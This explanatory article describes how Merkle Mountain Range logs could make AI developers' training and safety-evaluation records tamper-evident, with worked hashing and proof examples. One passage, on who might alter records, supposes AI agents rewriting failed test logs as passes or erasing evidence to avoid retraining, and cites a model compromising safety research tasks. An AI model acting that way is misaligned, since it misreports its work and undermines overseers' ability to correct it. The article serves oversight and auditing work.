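# Merkle Mountain Range logs as tamper-evident records of AI training and safety evaluations

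## AI records and the hashing that protects them

A Merkle Mountain Range (MMR) is a way to store a growing list of records so that anyone with a short fingerprint of the list can later check that a given record is in it and that nobody has changed the earlier records since. The structure comes from timestamping services and blockchains, and is partly named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. AI developers could use it to record how they train their models and test them for danger, but at the end of 2026 that use is still mostly limited to proposals and prototypes.

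Companies that build the most capable AI models publish the results of their own safety tests, and outsiders largely have to trust them about the evidence behind those results. If a company kept its internal records in a Merkle Mountain Range log, an outside auditor could at least confirm that nobody rewrote them between the test and the audit.

### What a developer keeps, and what it publishes

In a training run, software adjusts a model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behavior) to fit a large body of data. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025), in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, sort the record of a run into artifacts, parameters and metrics. Artifacts are files such as source code and model checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Parameters are values that stay fixed through the run, such as the size of the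 model. Metrics are values that change during the run, such as the model's error, power consumption and processor use. A full record would also list the datasets and every filter the team applied to them, but teams tend to record these worst. Padovani and colleagues note that teams often prepare data through ad hoc, repeated transformations and then lose track of the steps.

Many teams record all this with experiment trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases. Engineers use these tools to compare runs, and what they log reflects that purpose. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that they commonly logged performance but mostly did not log measures of fairness, privacy and explainability. GitHub projects are a weak guide to what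 a leading laboratory does internally, but this logging habit is probably widespread.

An auditor has to rely mostly on the training record, because repeating the training can't make up for a poor one. Aguirre and Millet (2024) point out in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that retraining is costly and that the same code and data can yield different weights each time.

The files from a safety evaluation include a plan, the exact version of the test, the exact model checkpoint, transcripts of what the model did, the grading rules, the scores, and the settings of the harness, which is the software used to run the test on the model. The scores mean little without the other files. The template in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes further items, such as a timeline from running a test to releasing its results, and whether the developer tested earlier versions of the model without reporting those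 tests.

Little of this reaches the system card, the report that a developer publishes alongside a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 runs to more than 200 pages but covers the sources of the training data in a few lines: public web pages up to May 2025, data from third parties, paid contractors and consenting users, and data that Anthropic generated itself. The company tested many checkpoints during training. For many of the dangerous-capability tests, it reports the result from whichever checkpoint scored highest, which is cautious but omits most of the individual runs.

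Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an effort to grade developers on disclosure, gives OpenAI one point on its first 29 indicators, which cover data, computing power and energy. OpenAI earned that point by naming its web crawler and explaining how sites can opt out. To earn the point for computing power, it would have had to publish a single number, such as "5 x 10^25 FLOPs", that any developer surely has on file.

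Companies report safety results somewhat better, though unevenly. The *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 model cards (shorter documents of the same kind) and finds that technical categories appear in over 90%, while safety-critical categories often appear in fewer than half. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concludes that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, and that the same is true across the industry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that readers can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

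One remedy is to let outside evaluators see more. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists the developer's assertions about its internal test runs, including conflicting results, under its minimal level of access. Because these assertions are not proof, an evaluator would want some way to tie them to a record that existed at the time.

### Changes to documents and changes to records

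A developer can change what it has published, or someone can change the internal records underneath. There are good public examples of the first.

OpenAI published its announcement of the model GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, 2026, took it down, and republished it later that afternoon with different numbers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared the Internet Archive's dated copies of the page. From 2:23 to 3:11 p.m., the page listed Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often the model makes things up, as 4.2%. The figure was 2% by 5:20 p.m. and 4.2% again the next evening. The score for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on a set of very hard mathematics problems changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.

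OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact checkpoint, harness and run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate. This explanation may well be right. Some of the changes favored Anthropic's models, which fits a hurried launch at least as well as manipulation. But an outsider can't tell whether 4.2% and 2% came from two real test runs or from a copying error. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card did not even say how many items were in the hallucination test.

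Anthropic has made similar changes publicly. The Opus 4.6 card has a changelog with four dates between February 6 and March 6, 2026. One exam score fell from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detection method caught three more instances of cheating by the model. Another entry narrows a commitment about "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to "all future frontier models". Anthropic explains that the earlier card, where it first made the commitment, already had the narrower wording, which anyone can check. An older copy of the Opus 4.6 card (Anthropic, 2026), without the changelog, is still online.

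In an older case, OpenAI changed a technical paper without a changelog. The paper, released with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, contained the line "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that OpenAI deleted the line within hours, but could not find a reason for the deletion. The Interconnects newsletter post *GPT-4.5* directed readers to the original version.

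*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined changes to safety frameworks rather than system cards. In safety frameworks, developers promise to run certain tests and act on the results. Zhu counted 392 material changes across eight revisions that came with some account of what had changed. The developers' accounts failed to identify 64% of these changes on a strict reading, and 30% on a lenient reading that gave credit for naming the general class of commitment. On the strict reading, 70% of changes that weakened a commitment went unidentified, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. The exact percentages deserve some caution because no human coded the changes independently of Zhu, and the reliability checks relied on language models. Zhu also found nine files that developers had replaced with altered text under the same web address or version label, so two people could have downloaded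 different versions of what appeared to be the same document.

All of these cases concern published text. A change to a database inside a company would leave no copy in the Internet Archive, so the public evidence can't show how often it happens.

### Who might alter a record

Senior management has the most obvious motive to falsify records, because a bad test result can delay a product. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. A company under such pressure would probably find it easier to interpret a result generously than to falsify a database. Falsifying becomes tempting later, when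 a regulator or court asks what the company knew at the time. Management is also the hardest party to guard against, since it controls the servers, passwords and staff. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. They think only the highest could rule out significant deception by the audited company, and they judge the top two infeasible for now.

An employee is likely to have smaller reasons for altering a record. Someone who ran the wrong version of a test, or skipped a step before a deadline, could change the record before anyone reviews it. Aguirre and Millet expect developers to have many incentives to under-report how much training went into a model and how many unplanned changes it took to get a working product. An engineer who made those changes personally has the same incentives, on a smaller scale.

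An intruder might want to erase the traces of a theft or hide that someone has added poisoned data to a training set. A hostile competitor or government could also gain from corrupting records to discredit the developer.

AI agents could also alter records. These models carry out long tasks on their own and often have permission to write files. An agent trying to finish its task could change the record of a failed run to show a pass. A model with aims of its own would have reason to remove evidence that might lead its developer to retrain it or hold it back. So far, the evidence that models would do this is indirect. Simula cites British government tests in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, though compromising a task is not the same as altering a log. Forlini mentions a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's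 models attacked another company, Hugging Face. It doesn't seem wise to assume that such agents would leave their own test records alone.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. The most common hash function, SHA-256, produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the input gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Someone who records a file's hash can therefore check later whether the file has changed, without keeping a copy of the original.

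A hash depends on exact bytes, so it can change even when a record's meaning does not. ConductAtlas' *Change record · Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026) shows a related problem. The site, which monitors companies' documents, recorded a change to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card in September 2026. It withdrew the record a month later because the supposed difference came from things like page titles and navigation links. A developer that hashes its records should use fixed files rather than web pages, whose menus may change.

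Different files with the same hash must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes. The records are protected only if nobody can find such files, a property called collision resistance. Finding any two files with the same SHA-256 hash by brute force would take around 2^128 attempts, a 39-digit number, while matching the hash of one particular existing file would take around 2^256. The smaller figure applies here because a developer writes its own records. If collisions were easy to find, it could prepare a flattering version and an honest version with the same hash, publish that hash, and later produce whichever suited it. The whole scheme relies on the assumption that the hash function is collision resistant, which nobody has proved.

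Because a hash does not identify who made it, the developer adds a digital signature using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from the holder of the private key. This stops an outsider from passing off a forged record as the developer's, but it doesn't stop the developer from signing a different version later, or a thief from signing with a stolen key.

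Publishing a hash can also serve as a commitment: the developer binds itself to some data now and shows the data later, or only to an auditor. A bare hash is risky for this purpose when the data are easy to guess. Suppose a developer publishes the hash of a hallucination rate to one decimal place. There are only 1,001 possible values from 0.0% to 100.0%, and anyone can hash them all in an instant and see which one matches. The usual fix is a salt, a long random value that the developer hashes together with the record:

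commitment = H(salt ∥ record)

Here H is the hash function and ∥ means joining two strings end to end. Someone who doesn't know the salt cannot feasibly guess the record from the hash. To open the commitment, the developer reveals the salt and the record, and the other party recomputes the hash. *Evaluation Cards* mentions one such use, hashes of non-public preregistration, which let a developer commit to a test plan before running the test while keeping the questions secret.

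### From a chain to a tree

Publishing a separate hash for each of thousands of records is clumsy. A hash chain reduces them to one. If L1, L2, L3 and so on are the salted hashes of the records, the chain starts with h1 = L1 and continues with h2 = H(h1 ∥ L2), h3 = H(h2 ∥ L3), and so on. Each value depends on every record up to that point, so changing the second record alters h2 and every later value. The latest value is therefore a fingerprint of the whole history.

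The chain is inefficient when the developer wants to reveal a single record. To prove that the first of a million records belongs to the chain, the developer must supply the hashes of all the others, about 32 megabytes, and the auditor must work through every step.

A Merkle tree makes this far cheaper. Kuznetsov, Rusnak and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Universal Merkle Tree Inclusion Proofs via OR Aggregation*, define it as a binary tree in which each leaf is the hash of a block of data and each node above is the hash of its two children. The single hash at the top is the root. With four records it looks like this:

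```
                  root = H(P12 ∥ P34)
                 /                   \
      P12 = H(L1 ∥ L2)         P34 = H(L3 ∥ L4)
        /         \              /         \
      L1          L2           L3          L4
   data list   settings    test plan     scores
```

Suppose the developer published the root in March, and in September an auditor asks for the test plan. The developer hands over the plan, its salt, and two hashes, L4 and P12. The auditor hashes the salt and the plan to get L3, combines L3 with L4 to get P34, combines P12 with P34, and compares the result with the March root. The data list, the settings and the scores stay confidential. If someone had relaxed the pass mark in the plan after seeing the scores, L3, P34 and the computed root would all be different, and no substitute hashes could make the root match unless that person had found a collision. In a tree of about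 a million records, the developer supplies 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

Hashing doesn't stop someone with write access from overwriting or deleting the test plan. It makes the record tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, meaning that someone can detect a change by comparing the record with an earlier hash. That earlier hash has to be stored somewhere the tamperer can't reach. If the root is in the same database as the records, whoever alters the plan can recompute L3, P34 and the root so that the hashes match the altered plan. A separate server inside the company may be enough to protect the hash from an AI agent or a junior employee, but protecting it from management requires storing it outside the company.

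A hash can't recover lost text. Zhu found that Anthropic publishes a changelog covering four versions of its compliance framework but has withdrawn the first three texts, so readers can't check the changes Anthropic reports. Published hashes would let someone who had saved an old copy show that it was genuine, but they wouldn't help anyone without a copy. None of these checks can detect that a record was false from the start or was never made.

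### When a log is worth the trouble

An archived copy is already mostly enough to detect changes to a public document. Saved copies revealed the changes to the Astra figures and the GPT-4.5 paper without help from the developer. Unlike a hash, a copy also shows what changed. But someone has to have saved one, and Zhu could not retrieve three versions of safety frameworks that were known to exist.

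Confidential records can't go into a public archive, but a developer can publish a hash of them. For example, it could bundle every file from one model's safety evaluation and print the bundle's hash in the system card. An auditor who receives the bundle a year later can recompute the hash and, if it matches the printed one, know that the bundle is unchanged. This takes almost no work, and a log seems to add little for one finished evaluation that the auditor will see in full.

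A single hash of a bundle works less well if the auditor may see only some of the files, because it can be checked only against the whole bundle. For a small collection, a list with one hash per file solves this problem. Zhu did roughly this for a few dozen framework documents. For a million transcripts, the root of a Merkle tree is the better choice.

The harder problem is that developers keep adding records. Anthropic tested checkpoints throughout the training of Opus 4.6 and was still correcting scores a month after the release. If a developer publishes a fresh hash every month, someone with the February and March hashes can't tell whether the March collection still contains everything from February without obtaining both collections in full. A log justifies its added complexity when a developer has a great many records, adds to them for months or years, and will show outsiders only a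 selection. An ordinary Merkle tree handles large numbers of records and selective disclosure well, but it is harder to extend. The four-record tree above is full, and there is no obvious place to add a fifth record.

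## How a Merkle Mountain Range stores a growing log

An MMR is a row of Merkle trees that get smaller from left to right. When a tree is full, the software leaves it unchanged and starts a new one beside it. Every tree is perfect, meaning it has no gaps and its number of leaves is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). Each tree is called a mountain, and the hash at its top is called a peak. Whenever the last two mountains are the same height, the software joins them into one mountain a level taller.

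### Adding a record

The log operator, here usually the AI developer, adds a record in these steps:

1. Hash the record with its salt to get a leaf, and write the leaf at the end of the log. For now it is a mountain of height 0.
2. If the last two mountains have the same height, hash their peaks together and write the result at the end of the log. It is the peak of a new mountain that replaces the two.
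3. Repeat step 2 until the last two mountains differ in height or only one mountain remains.

*COSE Receipts for MMRs* (Bryce, 2026) gives the same procedure in a few lines of code. It is a draft specification for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

Suppose a developer logs seven records. The software numbers all nodes, both leaves and joined hashes, in the order it writes them, starting from 0.

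| Record | Leaf | Joined hashes written next |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List of training data | 0 | none |
| 2. Test plan | 1 | 2 (from 0 and 1) |
| 3. Hazardous-capability score | 3 | none |
| 4. Test transcripts | 4 | 5 (from 3 and 4), then 6 (from 2 and 5) |
| 5. Settings for further training | 7 | none |
| 6. Second test plan | 8 | 9 (from 7 and 8) |
| 7. Second score | 10 | none |

The result is 11 nodes, numbered 0 to 10, in three mountains with peaks at 6, 9 and 10:

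```
            6
         /     \
       2         5         9
      / \       / \       / \
     0   1     3   4     7   8     10
```

The third record, the model's score on a test of whether it could help someone do serious harm, is node 3.

Now the developer finds a mistake in that score and logs a correction as the eighth record. The software writes its leaf as node 11. Node 10 is also a mountain of height 0, so the software joins the two as node 12. That mountain is as tall as the one under node 9, so it joins those as node 13. Finally, it joins 6 and 13 as node 14, and the log has a single peak:

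```
                         14
                 /                \
            6                         13
         /     \                   /      \
       2         5               9          12
      / \       / \             / \        /  \
     0   1     3   4           7   8     10    11
```

Nodes 0 to 10 are unchanged. The original score still has its leaf at node 3, and the correction is stored as a new leaf rather than replacing it. The software didn't have to read most of the older nodes, because it could compute the new parent nodes from the three old peaks and the new leaf.

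The log is still only tamper-evident. In *SoK*, a survey of such structures, Meyer (2023) objects to the usual name "append-only log" because an operator can create a second branch of the history, which outsiders can detect only afterwards.

### Finding the way around by arithmetic

Since the software only adds hashes to the end, it can store the whole structure in a flat file. If each hash takes 32 bytes, node 3 starts at byte 96 and node 14 at byte 448. The file doesn't need to list which nodes are joined to which, because the node numbers determine that.

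Bryce's draft finds a node's height by adding one to its number and writing the result in binary. If all the digits are 1s, the height is the number of digits minus one. Otherwise, the method is to subtract the largest power of two no greater than the result, add one, and check the digits again. Node 6 becomes 7, or 111 in binary, so its height is 2. Node 13 becomes 14, or 1110, which isn't all 1s. Subtracting 8 and adding 1 gives 7, so node 13 also has a height of 2. Each round moves left by the size of a perfect tree, to another node of the same height.

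The software uses this rule to decide when to merge, by checking the height of the next empty place in the file. After leaf 11, the next place is 12, which has a height of 1, so it must hold a joined hash. Places 13 and 14 have heights of 2 and 3, so they must hold joined hashes too. Place 15 has a height of 0, so the merging is done and the next record goes there. If the computer crashed just after writing leaf 11, the same check on restart would show that three joined hashes were missing.

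The mountains also correspond to the 1s in the number of records written in binary. Seven is 4 + 2 + 1, or 111 in binary, so the seven-record log has mountains with four leaves, two leaves and one leaf. *The Merkle Mountain Belt* (Cevallos, Hambrock and Stewart, 2025) gives the general rule that a mountain of height *i* exists exactly when the binary digit for 2^*i* is 1. Adding a record works like adding 1 in binary. Going from 111 to 1000 takes three carries, which correspond to the three merges above.

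The operator therefore cannot choose the shape of the tree. Anyone who hashes the same leaves in the same order by the same rules will get the same peaks.

It is also easy to count the nodes. Every record adds one leaf, and every merge leaves the log with one mountain fewer, so *n* records in *p* mountains must have gone through *n* − *p* merges. That makes

number of nodes = 2*n* − *p*

or 14 − 3 = 11 for the seven records. Since the numbering starts at 0, this is also the number of the next leaf.

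### From several peaks to one root

An outsider needs something short to hold on to. The operator can publish the peaks as a list, or combine them into a single hash, the root. Write N6 for the hash at node 6. The documentation for one software library, *Merkle mountain range*, combines the peaks from right to left, which for seven records gives

root = H(N6 ∥ H(N9 ∥ N10))

Programmers call this "bagging" the peaks, after the hikers' word for climbing every summit on a list. With eight records there is only one peak, so the root is N14. The intermediate hash H(N9 ∥ N10) never goes into the file, because the next record would make it useless.

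The operator then signs the root or the list of peaks, together with the log's size, to produce a signed log head.

A root takes up 32 bytes however long the log is, while a list of peaks grows slowly, reaching at most 19 hashes, or 608 bytes, for logs of up to a million records. The advantage of peaks is that they remain in the log as it grows. When an eighth record is added to a seven-record log, the old root does not appear in the new log, but the old peaks N6, N9 and N10 remain under N14, so a proof that led to N6 only needs to be extended. Bryce's draft has the operator sign the whole list. For a developer that publishes a log head every hour or every day, a few hundred extra bytes are negligible, so the list looks like the better choice.

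Implementations also differ in what they hash. Bryce puts a node's position, counted from 1, in front of its two children's hashes, so that N5 = H(6 ∥ N3 ∥ N4) instead of H(N3 ∥ N4). The same two children would give a different hash at any other position. An auditor's software has to follow the same convention as the operator's, or it will reject an honest log.

### The cost of a million records

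In binary, 1,000,000 has seven 1s, so a log of a million records has seven peaks. The largest mountain has 524,288 leaves and the smallest has 64. The file holds 2,000,000 − 7 = 1,999,993 hashes, which take up about 64 megabytes at 32 bytes each. About half of that is optional, since the software can recompute the joined hashes from the leaves. To keep adding records, the software needs only the seven peaks, which take up 224 bytes.

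At 100 kilobytes each, a million test transcripts take up 100 gigabytes, more than a thousand times the size of the hash file. The space the hashes take up would therefore be an odd reason for a developer to reject a log. Most of the expense comes from keeping the records and their salts for as long as an auditor might ask for them.

### Where the structure came from

Several people arrived at this design for different reasons, and none of them had AI in mind.

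*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log that outsiders can check without trusting whoever runs it. Existing designs used hash chains, which require long proofs. Crosby and Wallach instead used a growing Merkle tree, which they called a history tree. Once a subtree is full, its top hash is "frozen", meaning it never changes again. Frozen hashes are therefore safe to keep in write-once storage, and the paper writes them in the same order that an MMR numbers its nodes. One of its examples has seven events, with frozen hashes that correspond to nodes 6, 9 and 10 above.

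Crosby and Wallach's history tree puts a placeholder wherever a subtree is still empty and hashes up to a single root, while an MMR stops at the peaks. They also put a 0 in front of each event and a 1 in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them. Without such a precaution, an attacker could join N3 and N4 into one 64-byte string and pass it off as a record whose leaf is N5.

Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, devised and named the Merkle Mountain Range (MMR) in 2012 while working on OpenTimestamps, a service for proving that a file existed before a certain time. By his own account, he designed the structure for the opposite problem, proving that something was made after a certain time. The service would publish an unpredictable value every second, and anyone who quoted the value in a message would show that the message came later. Todd planned to put the service's per-second commitments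 into an MMR and publish the hash at the top. He wrote code for this but decided that too few people needed it.

In *Efficient Asynchronous Accumulators for Distributed PKI*, Reyzin and Yakoubov (2015) addressed another problem, which was how to keep an accumulator's proofs from going out of date. An accumulator is a short value that represents a whole set, so that anyone can check a proof that an item belongs to the set. Usually, every addition to the set makes the existing proofs out of date, but in a system spread across many computers, people can't keep fetching new ones. They wanted proofs that rarely need updating and that still work for someone holding an old accumulator value. Cevallos and colleagues describe the resulting accumulator as an MMR with the peaks left as a list, and Bryce defines the proofs in the IETF draft in terms of it.

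Meyer finds that research on timestamping and research on secure logs went on for years with few references to each other, so researchers independently reinvented the same ideas. Security researchers had worked out the main properties of the Merkle Mountain Range before Todd named it. This is mildly reassuring for anyone thinking of using the structure, because it shows that it is more than a blockchain fashion.

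### The Certificate Transparency tree

The most important structure related to the MMR is the one used in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In 2016, Todd wrote on the Bitcoin developers' mailing list, in reply to Cohen (2016) in *Merkle trees and mountain ranges*, that the Certificate Transparency standard "appears to have reinvented merkle mountain ranges" under the name of Merkle trees.

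*Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020), a paper mostly by Google researchers, defines the growing tree from the top down. The left side is the largest perfect tree that is smaller than the whole, and the right side is built in the same way from the remaining leaves. With seven records, the left side gets the first four, and the remaining three split into two and one. The root is then H(N6 ∥ H(N9 ∥ N10)), the same result as combining the peaks of the MMR from right to left. The two match at every size because the largest perfect tree is always the leftmost mountain.

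Small design choices can still change the hashes. Combining the peaks from left to right gives H(H(N6 ∥ N9) ∥ N10), a different root from the same three peaks. Bryce's position numbers change every joined hash in the log. Software written for Certificate Transparency would therefore fail to verify such a log, even though the two trees contain the same perfect subtrees.

An MMR and a Certificate Transparency log differ mainly in storage and proof format. An MMR's flat file suits cheap cloud storage, and keeping a second copy up to date means copying only the new bytes at the end. This is only a weak reason to prefer an MMR, because the operator of a Certificate Transparency log could store its full subtrees in the same order.

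Certificate Transparency has logs in everyday use and a published standard for its proof format, whereas the MMR proof format is still a proposal. Bryce's current draft expires on December 16, 2026, unless a new version replaces it, and an earlier draft, *Merkle Mountain Range for Immediately Verifiable and Replicable Commitments* (Bryce, 2024), has already expired. A developer that wants regulators and auditors to check its log with software they already have would probably do better with the Certificate Transparency format, which is no less secure.

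### Would a faster structure help?

The hash chain is the simplest way to keep a log. The newest alternative to the MMR is the Merkle Mountain Belt, which Cevallos and colleagues proposed in November 2025 to combine the hash chain's quick updates with the MMR's short proofs.

In a belt, the software does at most one merge for each new record and puts off the rest. The first seven records give the same mountains as before. When the eighth arrives, the software joins nodes 10 and 11 and stops, leaving mountains of four, two and two leaves. It joins the two pairs when the ninth record arrives, and the two mountains of four when the eleventh does. The software combines the peaks into a root in two stages, first within groups of neighboring mountains and then across the groups, so a new record affects only a few of the combined hashes.

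The table compares the three structures for a log that grows to a million records. Proof size is the number of hashes an auditor needs to check one record against a single root or, for the chain, against its latest value.

| | Hash chain | MMR | Merkle Mountain Belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hashes to add a record | 1 | 1 with a list of peaks, about 10 with a fresh root each time | 4 |
| Most hashes to add one record | 1 | 19 | 5 |
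| Proof for the newest record | 1 | 12 | 3 |
| Proof for the oldest record | 999,999 | 20 | about 25 |

Only the chain's proof for the oldest record is strikingly large. Crosby and Wallach report that for a log of 80 million events, a chain might need an 800-megabyte proof for a randomly chosen event, while their prototype produced one of about 3 kilobytes.

The belt is better than the MMR in the worst case, but its average is less impressive. An MMR operator that keeps a list of peaks does one merge per record on average. An operator that also computes a new root after every record can average two merges per record by combining the peaks from left to right. A laboratory would need to compute a root only when it signs a log head.

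Computing 19 merge hashes takes roughly 12 microseconds on a 3-gigahertz processor, based on the figure Todd gave in the exchange with Cohen of about 15 processor cycles per byte for SHA-256. Hashing a one-megabyte transcript to make its leaf takes about 5 milliseconds, some 400 times as long, and the developer has to do that whichever structure it picks.

Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 a second once they moved the digital signatures elsewhere, so signing had taken most of the time. A laboratory that logged a million records a day would add about 12 a second, which that single core could handle easily.

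The belt's shorter proofs for recent items don't help auditors much either. Cevallos and colleagues designed it for blockchain users, who mostly look up recent items, often from a phone. An auditor is more likely to check a test from months earlier, and for old records the belt's proofs are slightly longer than the MMR's, by about five hashes, or 160 bytes. That difference is too small to rule out the belt, but there is little reason to adopt it.

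A small laboratory might manage with a hash chain. With a thousand records, the longest proof is about 32 kilobytes, and the code is simpler to write and check than code for a Merkle Mountain Range. But the proofs could become too long if the developer later decided to log every transcript.

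## Proving that a record is in the log

An inclusion proof is a short list of hashes that connects one record to a peak, just as two hashes connected the test plan to the root of the four-record tree.

Suppose the developer signed a log head after the seventh record in the example above, and the auditor kept a copy. The head gives the number of records and the three peaks, N6, N9 and N10. Months later, the auditor asks for the third record, the hazardous-capability score. The developer sends the record, its salt, its position (node 3) and two hashes, N4 and N2. The auditor computes:

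1. N3 = H(salt ∥ record)
2. N5 = H(N3 ∥ N4)
3. N6 = H(N2 ∥ N5)

If the last result equals the N6 in the signed head, the same score was in the log when the developer signed.

The order of the hashes in each step matters, because H(N3 ∥ N4) and H(N4 ∥ N3) are different values. The auditor can work out the order from each node's position. The log software writes a parent immediately after its right child, so a node is a right child exactly when the next node in the file is taller. Node 4 is a leaf, like node 3, so node 3 is a left child and its hash goes first. Node 6 is taller than node 5, so node 5 is a right child and its hash goes second. Bryce's algorithm applies this rule at every step.

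Once the log has an eighth record, the developer adds N13 to the end of the proof, and the auditor computes one more hash, N14 = H(N6 ∥ N13). The first two hashes in the proof stay the same.

### The size of a proof

A proof needs one hash for each level of the mountain above the record. For a log of a million records, Composable Finance's *Merkle Mountain Ranges* lists mountains with heights of 19, 18, 17, 16, 14, 9 and 6. Just over half of the records are in the tallest mountain, and a proof for any of them needs 19 hashes, or 608 bytes. A proof for any of the newest 64 records needs only six. For a log of a billion records, the maximum is 29, because each doubling of the log adds one hash.

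No design that relies only on hashing can do fundamentally better if its checker is deterministic, meaning that it makes no random choices. *Merkle Trees Minimize Verifier Complexity in the ROM* (Patel and colleagues, November 2026) proved this, settling a longstanding question. The proof treats the hash function as a random oracle, an idealized function that returns an unrelated random value for each new input. Even then, the number of hashes the checker must compute grows with the logarithm of the number of records.

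A designer can still reduce the number of hashes the checker computes by making the proof longer, because the limit depends on how much data goes into each hash. A tree with 16 branches at every node needs only five levels for a million records, so the checker computes five hashes above the leaf instead of up to 19. But each step requires the hashes of the other 15 branches, so the proof is 75 hashes long, or 2,400 bytes. Since 19 small computations take only microseconds, an auditor wouldn't notice the time saved by the wider tree. A developer also has no reason to delay starting a log in the hope of a much better hash-based design.

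### Why an altered record fails

Suppose the third record gives a score of 62%, and the developer later wants it to be 26%. The developer shows one auditor the true score with a valid proof. To convince a second auditor that the score is 26%, it needs a proof that leads from 26% to the same N6, and it may put any hashes in that proof.

The two proofs start from different records but end at the same peak, N6, so the developer must have found a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. Comparing the proofs from the top down shows where it is. If the inputs to the last step differ, the collision is there. If they match, both proofs contain the same N5, and the comparison moves down to the step that produced it. If the inputs to that step differ, they are the collision. If they also match, both proofs contain the same N3, and the collision is between the records themselves,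 because one N3 was computed from 62% and the other from 26%.

*Error Credits* (2024), a paper on bounding the chance that a program using randomness goes wrong, gives the same reason for trusting ordinary Merkle trees. It also proves that a small checking program gives the right answer if the tree is correctly built. An auditor can't assume that the developer built the log correctly, but the comparison above doesn't need that assumption. Even if the developer put random bytes in place of N4, it couldn't present two different records at node 3.

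If the salt can be any length, a developer can change what a record says without finding a hash collision. The leaf is the hash of the salt followed by the record, and nothing marks where the salt ends. If the record reads "not safe to deploy", the developer could later move "not " to the end of the salt, and the record would read "safe to deploy" with the same leaf. To prevent this, the developer should fix the salt's length in advance, at 32 bytes for example, and the auditor should reject any other length.

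### A list of peaks or a single root

If the developer publishes a single root instead of the peaks, the proof must continue from the peak to the root. With seven records, the proof for the third record needs H(N9 ∥ N10) as a third hash. In a log of a million records, using a single root adds one hash to the longest proofs and six to the proof for the newest record.

The choice has a larger effect on old proofs. With a list of peaks, a proof changes only when its mountain merges with another. The proof for the third record changes when the log reaches 4 records and each time the log doubles after that, which makes 18 changes on the way to a million. A proof for any of the first 524,288 records in a million-record log works until the log reaches 1,048,576 records. With a single root, every new record changes the root, so all earlier proofs go out of date.

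A list of peaks also lets an auditor check a new proof against an old log head, which Cevallos and colleagues call old-commitment compatibility. Suppose the auditor has only the seven-record head and receives a proof containing N4, N2 and N13 from the eight-record log. The auditor can stop after two steps, at N6, and compare that with the old head. If the old head were a single root instead of a list of peaks, the auditor would also need H(N9 ∥ N10), which the new proof doesn't contain.

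Other structures face similar limits. *Lower Bounding Update Frequency in Short Accumulators and Vector Commitments* (Abusalah, Anthoine and colleagues, 2026) studies published values that, like a root, stay the same size however many items they cover. It proves lower limits on how often updates are necessary. *Merkle Mountain Ranges are Optimal* (Bonneau, Chen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the MMR is the best possible structure on this measure.

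While the developer cooperates, the choice matters little, because the developer can produce a proof for any past head from its stored hashes. It matters more to an outside evaluator whose contract has ended and who has only a saved proof. That proof is always valid with the head from the same date, whichever format the developer chose. With a list of peaks, it may also work with a head that the developer signs a year later, which is another reason to publish the peaks.

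### A standard format for receipts

A receipt is a proof packaged with the log operator's signature, so that someone can store it and check it later. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines a general format for receipts using COSE, a compact way of encoding signed data. The IETF published the format as a proposed standard in June 2026. The standard gives full details only for the Certificate Transparency tree, but Bryce's draft from the same month would extend it to MMRs.

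Under Bryce's draft, a receipt for the third record contains the position (3), the hashes N4 and N2, the names of the signature method and the type of log, and a signature on N6. It leaves out N6, so the auditor's software has to compute N6 from the record and the two hashes and then check the signature against the result. If the receipt included N6, poorly written software could verify the signature without checking that the record and the two hashes produce N6. Bryce also recommends that the software return a single yes or no, so that nobody takes a valid signature alone as proof that the record is in the log.

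Bryce's position numbers change the auditor's steps slightly:

- N5 = H(6 ∥ N3 ∥ N4)
- N6 = H(7 ∥ N2 ∥ N5)
- N14 = H(15 ∥ N6 ∥ N13), once the eighth record is in the log

The left and right order of the hashes already fixes a record's position if the software also checks the length of the proof. The numbers add a second safeguard. For example, someone who presented N5 as the leaf at node 3 would have to combine it with another hash under the number 6, but the real log combines N5 with N2 under the number 7.

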